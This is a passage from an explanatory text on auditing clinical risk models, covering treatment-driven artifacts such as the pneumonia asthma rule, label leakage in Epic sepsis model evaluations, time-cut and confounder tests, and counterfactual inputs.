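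An analyst could not have used accuracy to choose between the curves. Across ten datasets, the four best fitting methods had average AUROCs between 0.864 and 0.866. On the pneumonia data, trees reached 0.853 and splines 0.852.

However, tree-based models also produce jumps that are absent from the underlying relationship. When Chang and colleagues kept the real patients but generated new outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, these models still showed a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. The fitting method may therefore have partly caused at least two of the three dips in the real data.

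### The search procedure

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025), Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues turned this kind of curve reading into a search. They used the Pittsburgh project's larger pneumonia dataset and the intensive care patients from three successive versions of MIMIC, a collection of records from one Boston hospital.

They first fitted an explainable boosting machine to each dataset, with 100 bootstrap rounds instead of the default 10. Each round draws a new sample of patients from the data, allowing repeats, and refits the model. The spread of the 100 curves gives an interval around each point.

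The next step tests every cut point for a *discontinuity*, or jump. Let tⱼ be a cut point on the curve f, and let yⱼ be the height of the step that begins there. The test builds a second curve, f̃, which is identical to f except that it replaces the steps around tⱼ with a straight line:

f̃(x) = yⱼ₋₁ + (yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ₋₁) × (x − tⱼ₋₁) / (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ₋₁), for x between tⱼ₋₁ and tⱼ₊₁

The test statistic is the difference between the log-likelihoods of the observed deaths under the two curves:

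T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃)

A large positive T means that the jump explains the deaths much better than a gradual change would. Lengerich and colleagues simplify T to a signed sum that does not exactly equal this difference for a logistic model, so anyone reimplementing the test should compute both likelihoods in full. It is also safer to compute them on held-out patients, because the trees placed the jump to fit the training patients and T will tend to favor it in those patients.

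A separate test looks for a *non-monotonicity*, a place where the curve changes direction. It calculates a slope at each cut point,

sⱼ = (yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ₋₁) / (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ₋₁)

and keeps only whether the slope is positive or negative, ignoring zeros. (The published numerator reads yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ − 1, apparently a misprint.) A standard changepoint method then estimates where the sign switches, and the bootstrap rounds show how stable that place is.

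Lengerich and colleagues keep only the peaks, where risk rises and then falls. Most measurements have a healthy range with danger on either side, so a trough usually reflects normal physiology. A peak means that patients with a more extreme value die less often than patients with a moderately abnormal one, which is hard to explain without treatment or some other outside influence. However, the search would also discard a trough created by treatment. If the true risk were flat and doctors mostly treated patients with middle values, the resulting trough would look like a healthy range.

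The last step is to plot how often doctors gave particular treatments across the same values. If a treatment is used more often where the risk curve turns down, it may be causing the downturn.

Neither test can detect the asthma rule, because asthma is a yes-or-no input with a single step. It has no neighboring cut point from which to draw a line and no second slope to compare. For such inputs, someone still has to notice that the term has the wrong sign.

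### How treatment thresholds bend a curve

Lengerich and colleagues used simulations to show why treatment would produce these shapes. As in the invented cohort, the observed risk is a mixture of treated and untreated risk, but here the share of patients treated varies along the curve. The simulations combined four kinds of benefit (treatment flattens the risk, caps it, lowers the measurement or helps everyone equally) with doctors who either follow a treatment threshold strictly or use it as loose guidance. Strict adherence could produce jumps in the curve, which became peaks when doctors followed the threshold loosely.

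A variant of the invented cohort illustrates this numerically. Here, doctors ignore asthma and choose patients for intensive care by a blood test with six levels. The risk of death without intensive care rises steadily with the test level, and intensive care again multiplies that risk by 0.3. Each cell in the last three columns gives the observed death rate, with the share of patients treated in brackets.

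| Invented test level | Untreated risk | Strict threshold at 4 | Loose threshold | Gradual increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.0% (0%) | 5.0% (0%) | 5.0% (0%) |
| 2 | 10% | 10.0% (0%) | 9.3% (10%) | 9.3% (10%) |
| 3 | 15% | 15.0% (0%) | 11.9% (30%) | 12.9% (20%) |
| 4 | 20% | 6.0% (100%) | 10.2% (70%) | 15.8% (30%) |
| 5 | 25% | 7.5% (100%) | 9.3% (90%) | 18.0% (40%) |
| 6 | 30% | 9.0% (100%) | 9.0% (100%) | 19.5% (50%) |

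Under the strict threshold, observed risk falls from 15% to 6% between levels 3 and 4. If 1,000 patients are at level 4, 60 die. A straight line in log odds from level 3 to level 5 would predict a risk of 10.7% at level 4. For those 1,000 patients, T is about 13.4, so the deaths are roughly 700,000 times more probable under the jump than under the line. With 50 patients and the same death rate, T falls to about 0.7, and the deaths are only about twice as probable under the jump. Under the loose threshold, risk peaks at level 3, which the slope test would find.

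The last column is worrying because neither test detects that the model understates untreated risk. Doctors treat more patients as the level rises, but the observed risk still rises smoothly. At level 6, the model predicts a risk of 19.5% for a patient whose untreated risk is 30%.

The search can also miss the effect of a treatment when doctors choose the treatment threshold well. Some treatments harm mild cases and help severe ones, so the treated and untreated risks cross at some level of severity. If doctors start treating exactly there, the observed risk curve has no jump, even though the model predicts treated risk above that level. The search is therefore best at finding treatment that doctors apply unevenly or start too late, and finding nothing does not mean that the model predicts untreated risk.

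### What the search found

In the pneumonia data, after adjustment for the other recorded inputs, the odds of death were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower for those with asthma and 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease. The asthma figure is close to that in the invented cohort, where the odds were 22% lower (odds ratio 0.78). Lengerich and colleagues report that these effects do not depend on the type of model.

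Several laboratory values and vital signs also had odd curves. Risk jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mmHg. It rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney trouble, increased from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stayed level up to 80. Risk peaked at a creatinine of around 3.5 mg/dL, and values above 5, which indicate advanced kidney failure, were associated with better survival. Two widely used intensive-care severity scores, APACHE II and SOFA, have a creatinine cut-off at 3.5 mg/dL. Since the inputs cover the first 48 hours in hospital, some of them may reflect treatment.

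The MIMIC records allowed predicted risk to be compared with treatment. In all three versions, risk was low for a blood sodium of 135 to 145 mEq/L, rose above that range and fell again from 150. Patients above 155, who are severely short of water relative to salt, had a lower predicted risk than patients at 145. Water and electrolyte replacement became more common at about 150. Ranking patients for treatment by this curve would give some of the most dehydrated people low priority.

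In MIMIC-IV, the newest version, risk was highest at a creatinine of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that. Use of continuous dialysis, a slow form for unstable patients, rose steeply at 3 and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues concluded that dialysis had lowered the risk of the sickest kidney patients below that of healthier ones, and suggested that patients with lower creatinine might benefit from it too.

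This is plausible, but the timing only partly fits. The first rise in dialysis, at 3, coincides with the highest risk, and only the second comes after the peak. The patients may also differ. Many people with a very high creatinine have long-standing kidney failure and already live on dialysis, while a moderate rise in an intensive care patient can mean that a severe infection is causing organ failure. The second group could die more often even if both received identical care. We cannot tell from the plot of treatment use which explanation is right, because confounding by indication affects dialysis as much as intensive care. Lengerich and colleagues say that prospective studies are needed to establish the causal link.

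They also interpret changes between the versions of MIMIC as improvements in care. The steep rise in risk with urea nitrogen shrank over the years, and jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out, although one at 80 remained. Better care could explain these changes, but so could sample size, at least for age. Jumps that arise by chance shrink as data accumulate, and MIMIC-IV has 76,540 hospital stays, compared with 24,509 in MIMIC-II.

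### Odd curves with other causes

Filling in missing values can produce the same shapes in a risk curve as treatment does. In the intensive-care records that Chang and colleagues studied, risk dropped sharply at exactly 332 on a scale of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Doctors seldom measure this in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had replaced the missing values with the average, 332, so many low-risk patients were recorded at that value.

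Caruana and colleagues found that the heart-rate curve in the pneumonia data was strangely flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, the range that includes most healthy adults. No patient had a recorded value in that range because the database coded normal heart rates as 0. An auditor should look at a histogram of the input before considering any medical explanation.

Sparse data are a more common problem. The pneumonia model predicts a lower risk above age 100, but very few patients were over 95, and Caruana and colleagues thought the drop was probably mild overfitting. Lengerich and colleagues rely on bootstrap intervals to help spot such regions. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, call these intervals "only heuristically justified" and derive an alternative supported by a proof. The proof assumes that the true curve has no jumps,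 so it offers the least support at jumps, where this search most needs reliable intervals. Splines can also mislead. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) reports fitted splines with pronounced bends in regions that contained no data.

A model can also split an effect between correlated inputs, leaving each part too small to notice. In the invented cohort, the asthma term is −0.25 in log odds. Suppose the hospital also recorded inhaler prescriptions, and all the patients with asthma had one but no other patients did. The model could then give −0.125 to each input and make the same predictions. Each term would appear to lower the odds of death by only 12%, and an auditor who checked the largest effects first might never reach them. Fitting the inputs in turn, as InterpretML does, tends to divide an effect in this way. Fitting the most useful input first tends to give the whole effect to one input, which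 can hide the rule if the auditor looks only at the other. The pneumonia data include asthma, chronic lung disease and wheezing, so their percentages are best read together.

### Expert judgement and editing by hand

Someone has to judge which curves contradict physiology, and doctors can find a plausible explanation for almost any shape. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a physician reviewing a sepsis model built on the records of 26,564 children. Predicted risk was lowest for children who took about five fewer breaths a minute than normal for their age. The team accepted this as realistic, reasoning that healthy adults breathe more slowly than the textbook range suggests, even though the patients were children.

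The physician used GAM Changer, a program that displays each curve and lets the user redraw it. The temperature curve had a small dip in risk between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that treatment caused the dip, because doctors may first give a fever-reducing drug and wait, delaying sepsis treatment until after the period the model covers. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not make these children look healthier than they were, drew a straight line across a peak near 96°F to remove it, and forced the curve to rise steadily from 104 to 105.5°F.

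These edits are cautious because they mostly raise predicted risk. But this model predicts whether a child received sepsis treatment, not whether the child had sepsis, and smoothing a temperature curve does not fix this.

GAM Changer has some protection against careless editing. After each change, it recalculates accuracy for all patients and for chosen subgroups, and shows which other characteristics the affected patients share. It also keeps a history so the user can undo any step. But as with held-out testing, accuracy is a poor guide to whether an edit is right. In the invented cohort, the right edit changes the asthma term from −0.25 to +0.81, the logarithm of the untreated odds ratio of 2.25, but the user could not get that number from anything on the screen. Tests against untreated outcomes are needed to determine whether deleting the term would be enough to repair the model.

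Before doctors see the curves, they can write down whether they expect each input to raise or lower the prediction. This takes little effort, and they then have to account for each surprise instead of explaining it away. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* that language models could describe additive models and point out suspicious features, so they may be able to help with the first reading. The review still needs a doctor who knows how the hospital treats its patients.

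### Reading a black-box model at second hand

Many clinical models are neural networks or large collections of trees, which have no curves to inspect. One workaround is a *surrogate*, a readable model trained to reproduce the black box's predictions. Another is an attribution method such as SHAP, which divides each prediction among the patient's inputs. *DNAMite* (2024) describes such methods as inexact and prone to approximation bias. In an additive model, two patients with the same creatinine get the same contribution from it, but in a black box that contribution can depend on the patient's other inputs, so there may be no single curve to test for a jump.

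A surrogate can match a black box closely and still omit the dangerous rule. Suppose the black box's predicted log odds have a standard deviation of 1, and 10% of patients have asthma, which lowers their log odds by 0.25 and is unrelated to the other inputs. Asthma accounts for 0.25² × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.6%, of the variance in the log odds. A surrogate that ignored asthma could still explain 99% of the variance.

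Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, measured how well this kind of reading works. They trained models on data from a large international stroke trial, planted one fault in each of 24 copies and left 8 models without a planted fault. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could only submit invented patients and see the predictions. Its surrogates, which are readable models built to imitate the originals, explained 97.6% of the variation in the log odds on average, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's simpler surrogate. Both did worst on neural networks, where GPT-6 Astra's surrogates explained 94.1% and the analyst's explained 92.5%.

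The language model found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits. A short script written for the purpose, with a list of established risk factors and their directions, found all 24 faults. The one fault the language model missed was the reversed risk factor with the smallest effect, which averaged 0.29 in log odds. The asthma effect in the pneumonia model is even smaller, at about 0.22.

Of 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% were false alarms. Most of the false alarms described real steps in the model that were too small to count, and 15% of all checked reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. Audits of explainable boosting machines produced an average of 22.5 reports each, compared with 1.5 for logistic regressions. The staircase curves that make treatment thresholds visible therefore also give an auditor much more to sort through.

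Liu and Yang then tested whether unexpected relationships in the clean models reappeared in patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% of the 601 relationships did, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. This test is a useful check for noise that an auditor can run before asking doctors to explain a curve. Like any test on patients who received the same kind of care, it cannot show that a rule is not treatment-driven.

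## Testing whether accuracy depends on care that has already begun

The pneumonia models scored each patient once. Many newer hospital models recalculate the score every few minutes throughout a stay, using more data as doctors order tests and start drugs. Such a model can look accurate because its inputs reflect what doctors have already done. Sepsis models are prone to this problem, called label leakage.

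Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at one o'clock. If antibiotics are among the model's inputs, the score can jump in response at 12:20. An evaluator who counts every score before one o'clock will credit the model with forty minutes' warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

The *time-cut test* takes such scores out of the evaluation. The auditor needs the time of every score and every order, and then proceeds as follows:

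1. List the orders that show that a clinician suspects the outcome. For sepsis these might be antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture and a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.
2. For each hospital stay, find the time of the first such order and the time at which the patient met the criteria for the outcome.
3. Discard every score after the earlier of those two times.
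4. Recompute the model's accuracy and compare it with the accuracy of all scores up to the outcome.

Orders are a proxy for a doctor's suspicion, which nobody records. A doctor may worry about a patient for an hour before ordering anything, so some leakage can remain even after excluding scores made after the order. A doctor may also order lactate routinely, in which case the same rule excludes scores that could still have helped.

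### The first Epic sepsis model

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, applied this test to version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model. The model comes with Epic Systems' medical-record software. Epic serves 54% of American patients, according to a company figure in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Version 1 is a form of logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. The University of Michigan's hospital alerted staff when a score reached 6.

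The study covered 77,582 hospitalizations between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of the four kinds of order before the patient met the sepsis criteria. For each stay, the investigators used the highest score before the cut-off, because an alert fires the first time a score crosses the threshold.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
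|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first treatment indicator | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 figure has little clinical meaning because it includes scores from after the patient had become septic. Under the strictest cut, 5% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, about the same as in the whole cohort, so an alert did not indicate a higher risk of sepsis.

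Kamran and colleagues also analyzed one kind of order at a time, keeping only scores from before that order. Of these analyses, accuracy fell most with the blood culture as the cutoff (AUROC 0.53) and hardly at all with fluids (0.61). The AUROC was 0.49 when the cutoff was the first test order of either kind, and 0.55 when it was the first antibiotic or fluid order. Doctors may order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so this pattern is consistent with leakage. It is also consistent with the simpler explanation that test orders tend to come before treatment orders and an earlier cutoff makes prediction harder.

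### What a drop can mean besides leakage

Cutting off the data earlier leaves the model with a shorter record. When the first treatment indicator appeared, the median septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when the sepsis criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues therefore divided the septic patients into five groups by how many orders they had when treatment began. The model did worse before the first indicator in all five groups, but the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose.

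Their second control was a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC was 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria and 0.51 before the first indicator, a fall of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. If the Epic model would also have lost 0.09 without using orders, its use of orders explains only about 0.06 of its fall. This is a rough estimate, since the models differed in other ways and nursing scores can also reflect someone's concern about the patient. But it suggests that most of the fall came from predicting earlier, when the task was harder and less information was available.

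The patients who remain can also be harder to classify. When sepsis is obvious, doctors act at once, so the model has few or no scores before the first order. Kamran and colleagues excluded patients who received treatment before their first vital signs. A time cut therefore gives more weight to patients whose illness was unclear.

None of this explains why the AUROC fell *below* 0.5, since a model with no information would score 0.5 on average. The likely reason is that the investigators used each stay's highest score. Septic patients met the criteria a median of 5 hours into their stay, while the other patients stayed a median of 86 hours. If the investigators counted the whole stay for patients without sepsis, as the article implies, those patients had many more chances to produce a high score. If each score had a 5% chance of crossing the alert threshold at random, the chance of at least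 one alert would be 40% with 10 independent scores and over 99% with 100. A real patient's successive scores resemble each other, so the effect is smaller in practice but in the same direction.

Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, measured this effect on 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin. They paired each patient without sepsis with a septic patient and stopped counting scores at the same number of hours after admission. This matching raised the AUROC of the highest-score method by 0.08, with no change to the model. Kamran and colleagues describe no such matching, so their 0.47 probably understates how well the Epic model predicted sepsis before treatment. Their 0.87 is probably too high, because every score counted and septic patients, who stayed a median of 268 hours, had the most chances for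 a high one.

Do and colleagues also found that predictions made further ahead of sepsis were generally less accurate. Leakage may explain some of this drop, because their model's inputs included markers for whether each measurement was available.

An auditor can separate these explanations by matching the length of the scoring period and applying the same cut to a comparison model without orders. The part of the drop that remains after both steps is the best evidence of leakage.

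### Version 2 and the patients left out

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It uses boosted trees instead of logistic regression, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems that had all made this adjustment. They repeated the time cut, using the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as the sign that a clinician had recognized sepsis.

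| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinician recognition | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20.0% |

Version 2 lost at most 0.03 at any site. When it correctly flagged a septic patient, it did so a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians recognized the sepsis, depending on the site. Version 2 also outperformed version 1 on the same patients at every site. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organizations were still using version 1 in August 2025, compared with 95 using version 2.

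Differences between the two studies limit the comparison with 2024. In the new study, version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 before patients met the sepsis criteria, above the 0.62 that Kamran and colleagues had found. The model had not changed, so the patients and the definition of sepsis must account for some of the difference in scores.

The last column of the table shows another limit. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count result yet, because those scores vary too much. The investigators therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a result. This removed nearly a third of the sepsis cases at Michigan, and the model would have given no reliable warning for those patients.

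The study's definition of sepsis also required both a culture and antibiotics. A septic patient whom doctors never recognized would count as a patient without sepsis, and a correct alert for that patient would count as a false alarm. The evaluation can therefore show that the model flags patients before doctors act, but not that it finds patients whom doctors would have missed. Version 2 was also issuing live alerts during the study, which may have prompted some of the orders that defined sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

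### How the definition of the outcome changes the result

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of live alerts by running version 2 silently, so clinicians never saw the scores. They had trained it locally on the Sepsis-3 definition, and they tested it against three definitions of sepsis on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals.

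| Definition and main use | What sets the time of onset | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, research | Culture or antibiotics | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1, hospital quality reporting | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, public health surveillance | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 | 0.85 |

When the investigators kept only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order, accuracy fell slightly under SEP-1 and did not fall under the other two definitions. Accuracy could hardly have fallen under Sepsis-3, because that definition places onset at the first culture or antibiotic, so the standard evaluation had already discarded nearly all the scores that the time cut would remove. SEP-1 dates onset by the patient's condition, so orders can come well before onset, and the test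 can show whether accuracy depends on scores recorded after them.

Counting only predictions made before the first lactate order lowered the Sepsis-3 AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues concluded that accuracy did not fall significantly under any definition when they counted only predictions made before clinicians recognized sepsis. That conclusion holds for cultures and antibiotics but is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. The lactate cutoff may also have changed which patients the analysis compared. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, and this measure tends to rise when the outcome is more common among the remaining patients.

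Version 2's inputs still include clinicians' actions, since Dutta and colleagues list medications and procedures among them. The small drop under SEP-1 is the best evidence that the model does not depend heavily on these actions, because the patient's condition set the time of onset and the alerts could not have influenced care.

Using the highest score can also make version 2 look more accurate than it is. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the model without local adjustment on 31,951 hospitalizations. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used the highest score from each stay, but 0.62 when they compared patients at the same hour of their stay and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Wong and colleagues found a smaller gap, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual predictions over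 a four-hour horizon. Applying the time cut to individual predictions as well as to the highest scores would show whether a small drop in accuracy depends on the method of scoring.

### Removing clinicians' actions, or using nothing else

A companion test keeps the predictions that a time cut removes, and retrains the model without inputs that record what clinicians did. If accuracy before the first order stays the same, those inputs were not necessary for early warning. If accuracy falls only after the first order, the inputs were mainly helping the model base its predictions on care that had already begun.

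*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) separates the decision to order a test from its result. Ordering a non-routine troponin test, which checks for heart damage, shows that a doctor suspects a heart attack, while the troponin level describes the patient. If an auditor deletes the order but keeps the result, the presence of a result still reveals that someone ordered the test. The auditor therefore also has to remove test counts, order times and markers for missing values, or restrict the model to measurements that nurses take from everyone.

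Retraining requires the original data and method, which a hospital that buys a commercial model rarely has. The comparison model in the 2024 Epic study was a substitute for retraining. It could show how a model without orders behaves, but not how the Epic model would have behaved without them.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could make predictions from clinicians' actions. They used billing records for 42.9 million admissions at 973 American hospitals, which listed the tests, drugs and procedures each patient received but contained no test results, vital signs or notes. They trained a neural network on the charges from the first calendar day, along with demographic and admission details, and compared it with published models that had used the full medical records of 216,221 patients.

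| Outcome | AUROC from first-day charges | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The charge-based model came close to the accuracy of the full-record models despite serious disadvantages. For example, it had only half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm, while the full-record models always had 24 hours. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues concluded that models with similar accuracy may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", and proposed these figures as a minimum that a model should exceed before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients.

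The benchmark is useful, but it does not show that the full-record models relied on clinicians' behavior. Sicker patients have worse test results and more tests, so two models can reach similar accuracy using different information. The investigators also found that demographic and admission details alone captured most of the signal. Part of the score of 0.89 therefore reflects facts such as the patient's age, which are not leakage. The two sets of models also used data from different patients and hospitals.

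A second result supports the interpretation of Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues more directly. A model trained only on heart attack patients predicted the outcomes of later heart attack patients better than the model trained on everyone, despite having far less data. They suggest that the same doctor's order can mean different things in different patients, so a model that learns from orders does better once doctors have settled the diagnosis.

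They also describe how such a model could mislead a doctor. A doctor might order a test for a dangerous condition, get a normal result, and stop worrying. The model may still report a high risk because the test was ordered. The doctor might then investigate further to find the reason for the prediction, when it reflects only the doctor's own earlier suspicion.

### Testing predictions against a suspected confounder

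An auditor who has only a table of predictions, outcomes and orders can use the test developed by Spisak (2022) in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*. The test uses the outcome y, the model's prediction ŷ and a suspected confounder c, such as whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics before the model computed the score. Spisak uses "confounder" for any variable that should not influence the prediction, whether or not it is a common cause in the causal graph.

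An association between ŷ and c is weak evidence that the model relies on treatment, because septic patients should receive both higher scores and more antibiotics. The *partial confounder test* therefore checks whether the two are still associated among patients with the same outcome. Its null hypothesis is that ŷ is independent of c given y.

To test this, the program creates many shuffled copies of c that keep its relationship with y but break any further link with ŷ. It first estimates q(c | y), the probability of each value of c given the outcome. It then picks random pairs of patients, i and j, and decides whether to swap their values of c, with odds of

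q(cⱼ | yᵢ) × q(cᵢ | yⱼ) / (q(cᵢ | yᵢ) × q(cⱼ | yⱼ))

Suppose 70% of septic patients and 10% of the others receive antibiotics. The odds of moving antibiotics from a treated patient without sepsis to an untreated septic patient are 0.7 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.1), or 21 to 1, and the odds of the reverse swap are 1 to 21. In the shuffled copies, antibiotics therefore still go mostly to septic patients, but not especially to those with high scores.

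The program then calculates R², the share of variation that c and ŷ have in common, for the real data and for every copy. The P value is the share of copies whose R² is at least as large as that of the real data. A small P value means the outcome alone does not explain the association between the predictions and the antibiotics.

The test does not require access to the model or retraining. In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 patients, it detected a confounder at least 94% of the time when the confounder explained about 4% of the variation in the predictions. With 100 patients, the confounder had to explain about 12% for the test to detect it 75% to 98% of the time. Spisak also applied the test to models that diagnosed autism from the brain scans of 866 people. The predictions depended on which center had made the scan, and one of two standard corrections failed to remove this bias.

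A related *full confounder test* swaps the roles of the outcome and the confounder c, and checks whether the predictions are independent of the outcome given c. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* explains that a small P value in this test indicates that the confounder does not entirely drive the model. A small P value is therefore reassuring here, unlike in the partial test, where it is a warning.

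Septic patients are not all equally ill, which can make the test reject a model wrongly. This problem is less serious for scanner centers. Patients with the lowest blood pressure may receive antibiotics first, and a model that uses only blood pressure will also give them the highest scores. Predictions and antibiotics are then associated among patients with the same outcome, so the test will reject the model even though it uses no treatment orders. Also holding recorded severity fixed would help, but unrecorded severity would still cause false alarms. In a cohort as large as the Epic one, even a trivial association can produce a tiny P value, so the size of R² matters more than the P value.

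### Why these tests miss the asthma rule

All of these tests check for care that has already begun when the model makes its prediction, but the care behind the asthma rule comes afterwards.

In the invented cohort, the hospital computes the score on arrival, before any doctor has placed an order. The time cut therefore removes no scores, and the AUROC of the model with the dangerous rule stays at 0.51. Retraining without treatment variables also changes nothing, because the model never included any.

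If early antibiotics stop an infection before it damages any organs, the patient may never meet the criteria for sepsis and will be labeled as not having it. A model trained on such records can learn that the signs that prompted the early treatment are harmless. Discarding the scores from after the antibiotics were given doesn't change that label.

The partial confounder test cannot distinguish the dangerous model, which uses the asthma rule, from a correct one if an auditor uses the *later* treatment as c. Among the invented patients who survived, 91% of those with asthma had been in intensive care, compared with 11% of the others. The dangerous model's predictions depend on asthma, so the test would find a strong association with intensive care and reject the model. It would also reject the model that gives the correct untreated risks of 20% and 10%, because those predictions depend on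 asthma too. R² is identical for the two models because each gives one value to patients with asthma and another to everyone else.

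## Changing one fact in the input and comparing predictions

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a fact is to change that fact in a patient's record, run the model again and compare the two predictions. The auditor only needs to submit records, so the test also works on a commercial model whose formula is secret. In the invented cohort, changing the asthma entry from "yes" to "no" raises an ordinary model's prediction from 7.4% to 9.3%.

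This comparison shows that the model uses asthma and treats it as protective, but it does not show that this is wrong. The model does not include the 10 percentage points that asthma adds to the untreated risk, so an auditor who did not already know that asthma is dangerous would have no reason to object.

The size of the change is no guide either, as three models of the invented cohort show:

| Invented model | Prediction with asthma | After removing asthma | Change in points |
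|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the asthma rule | 7.4% | 9.3% | +1.9 |
| Trained without the asthma entry | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0 |
| Gives the true untreated risk | 20% | 10% | −10 |

An auditor who chose the model whose prediction changed least would pick the second model, which ignores asthma, and would rank the correct model last. To judge whether a change in prediction is wrong, the auditor needs outside knowledge, from physiology or from the outcomes of untreated patients.

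### Flips and counterfactual inputs

Changing only the asthma entry is a simple flip. *DeVisE* (2025) describes 166,731 hospital admission notes altered this way, each differing from an original in one demographic fact or one vital sign. A *counterfactual input* also changes whatever follows from the altered fact. In *Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs* (2026), for example, the researchers changed the heart rate in bedside recordings by stretching or compressing the electrocardiogram, the optical pulse signal and the arterial pressure wave together, because all three must show the same heart rate.

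To work out what else should change, the auditor needs a *structural causal model*, which is a causal graph with an equation for each variable:

xₖ = fₖ(paₖ, uₖ)

Here paₖ stands for the variable's direct causes in the graph, and uₖ for all the unrecorded factors that gave this patient this particular value. Suppose that in the invented hospital asthma adds 4 breaths a minute to a patient's breathing rate, so that rate = 20 + 4 × asthma + u. A patient with asthma takes 30 breaths a minute. The counterfactual record takes three steps:

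1. Infer the patient's unobserved factors. Since 30 = 20 + 4 + u, u is 6.
2. Set asthma to 0.
3. Recompute what follows from it, keeping u the same. The breathing rate becomes 20 + 0 + 6 = 26.

Flipping only the asthma entry leaves the patient's breathing rate at 30, while the counterfactual input also lowers the rate to what it would have been without asthma. Suppose a model subtracts 0.25 from the log odds of death for asthma and adds 0.05 for each breath per minute. The flip raises the log odds by 0.25, which exposes the rule. The counterfactual input raises them by only 0.05, because the slower breathing subtracts 0.20. The flip isolates the model's use of the asthma entry, and the counterfactual input gives the score this patient would have received if they had never had asthma. An auditor looking for a treatment-driven rule should run both.

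The first step is harder for yes-or-no variables, because the record does not determine u. In the invented cohort, 90% of asthmatic patients and 10% of the others go to intensive care. In one equation that fits, u is a random number between 0 and 1, and asthmatic patients go to intensive care if u is below 0.9, while others go if it is below 0.1. Under this equation, an asthmatic patient who went to intensive care had a 0.1/0.9, or 11%, chance of going there without asthma. In another equation, the rule for asthmatic patients is the same, but patients without asthma go if u is *above* 0.9. This equation fits the same records, but that chance is now zero. More data cannot show which equation is right, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without asthma.

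### Chest drains, where the right answer is known

The method is stronger when the auditor knows the correct output after the edit. For example, whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung is a fact about the image, so if an editing program removes the collapse, a classifier that still predicts one is wrong.

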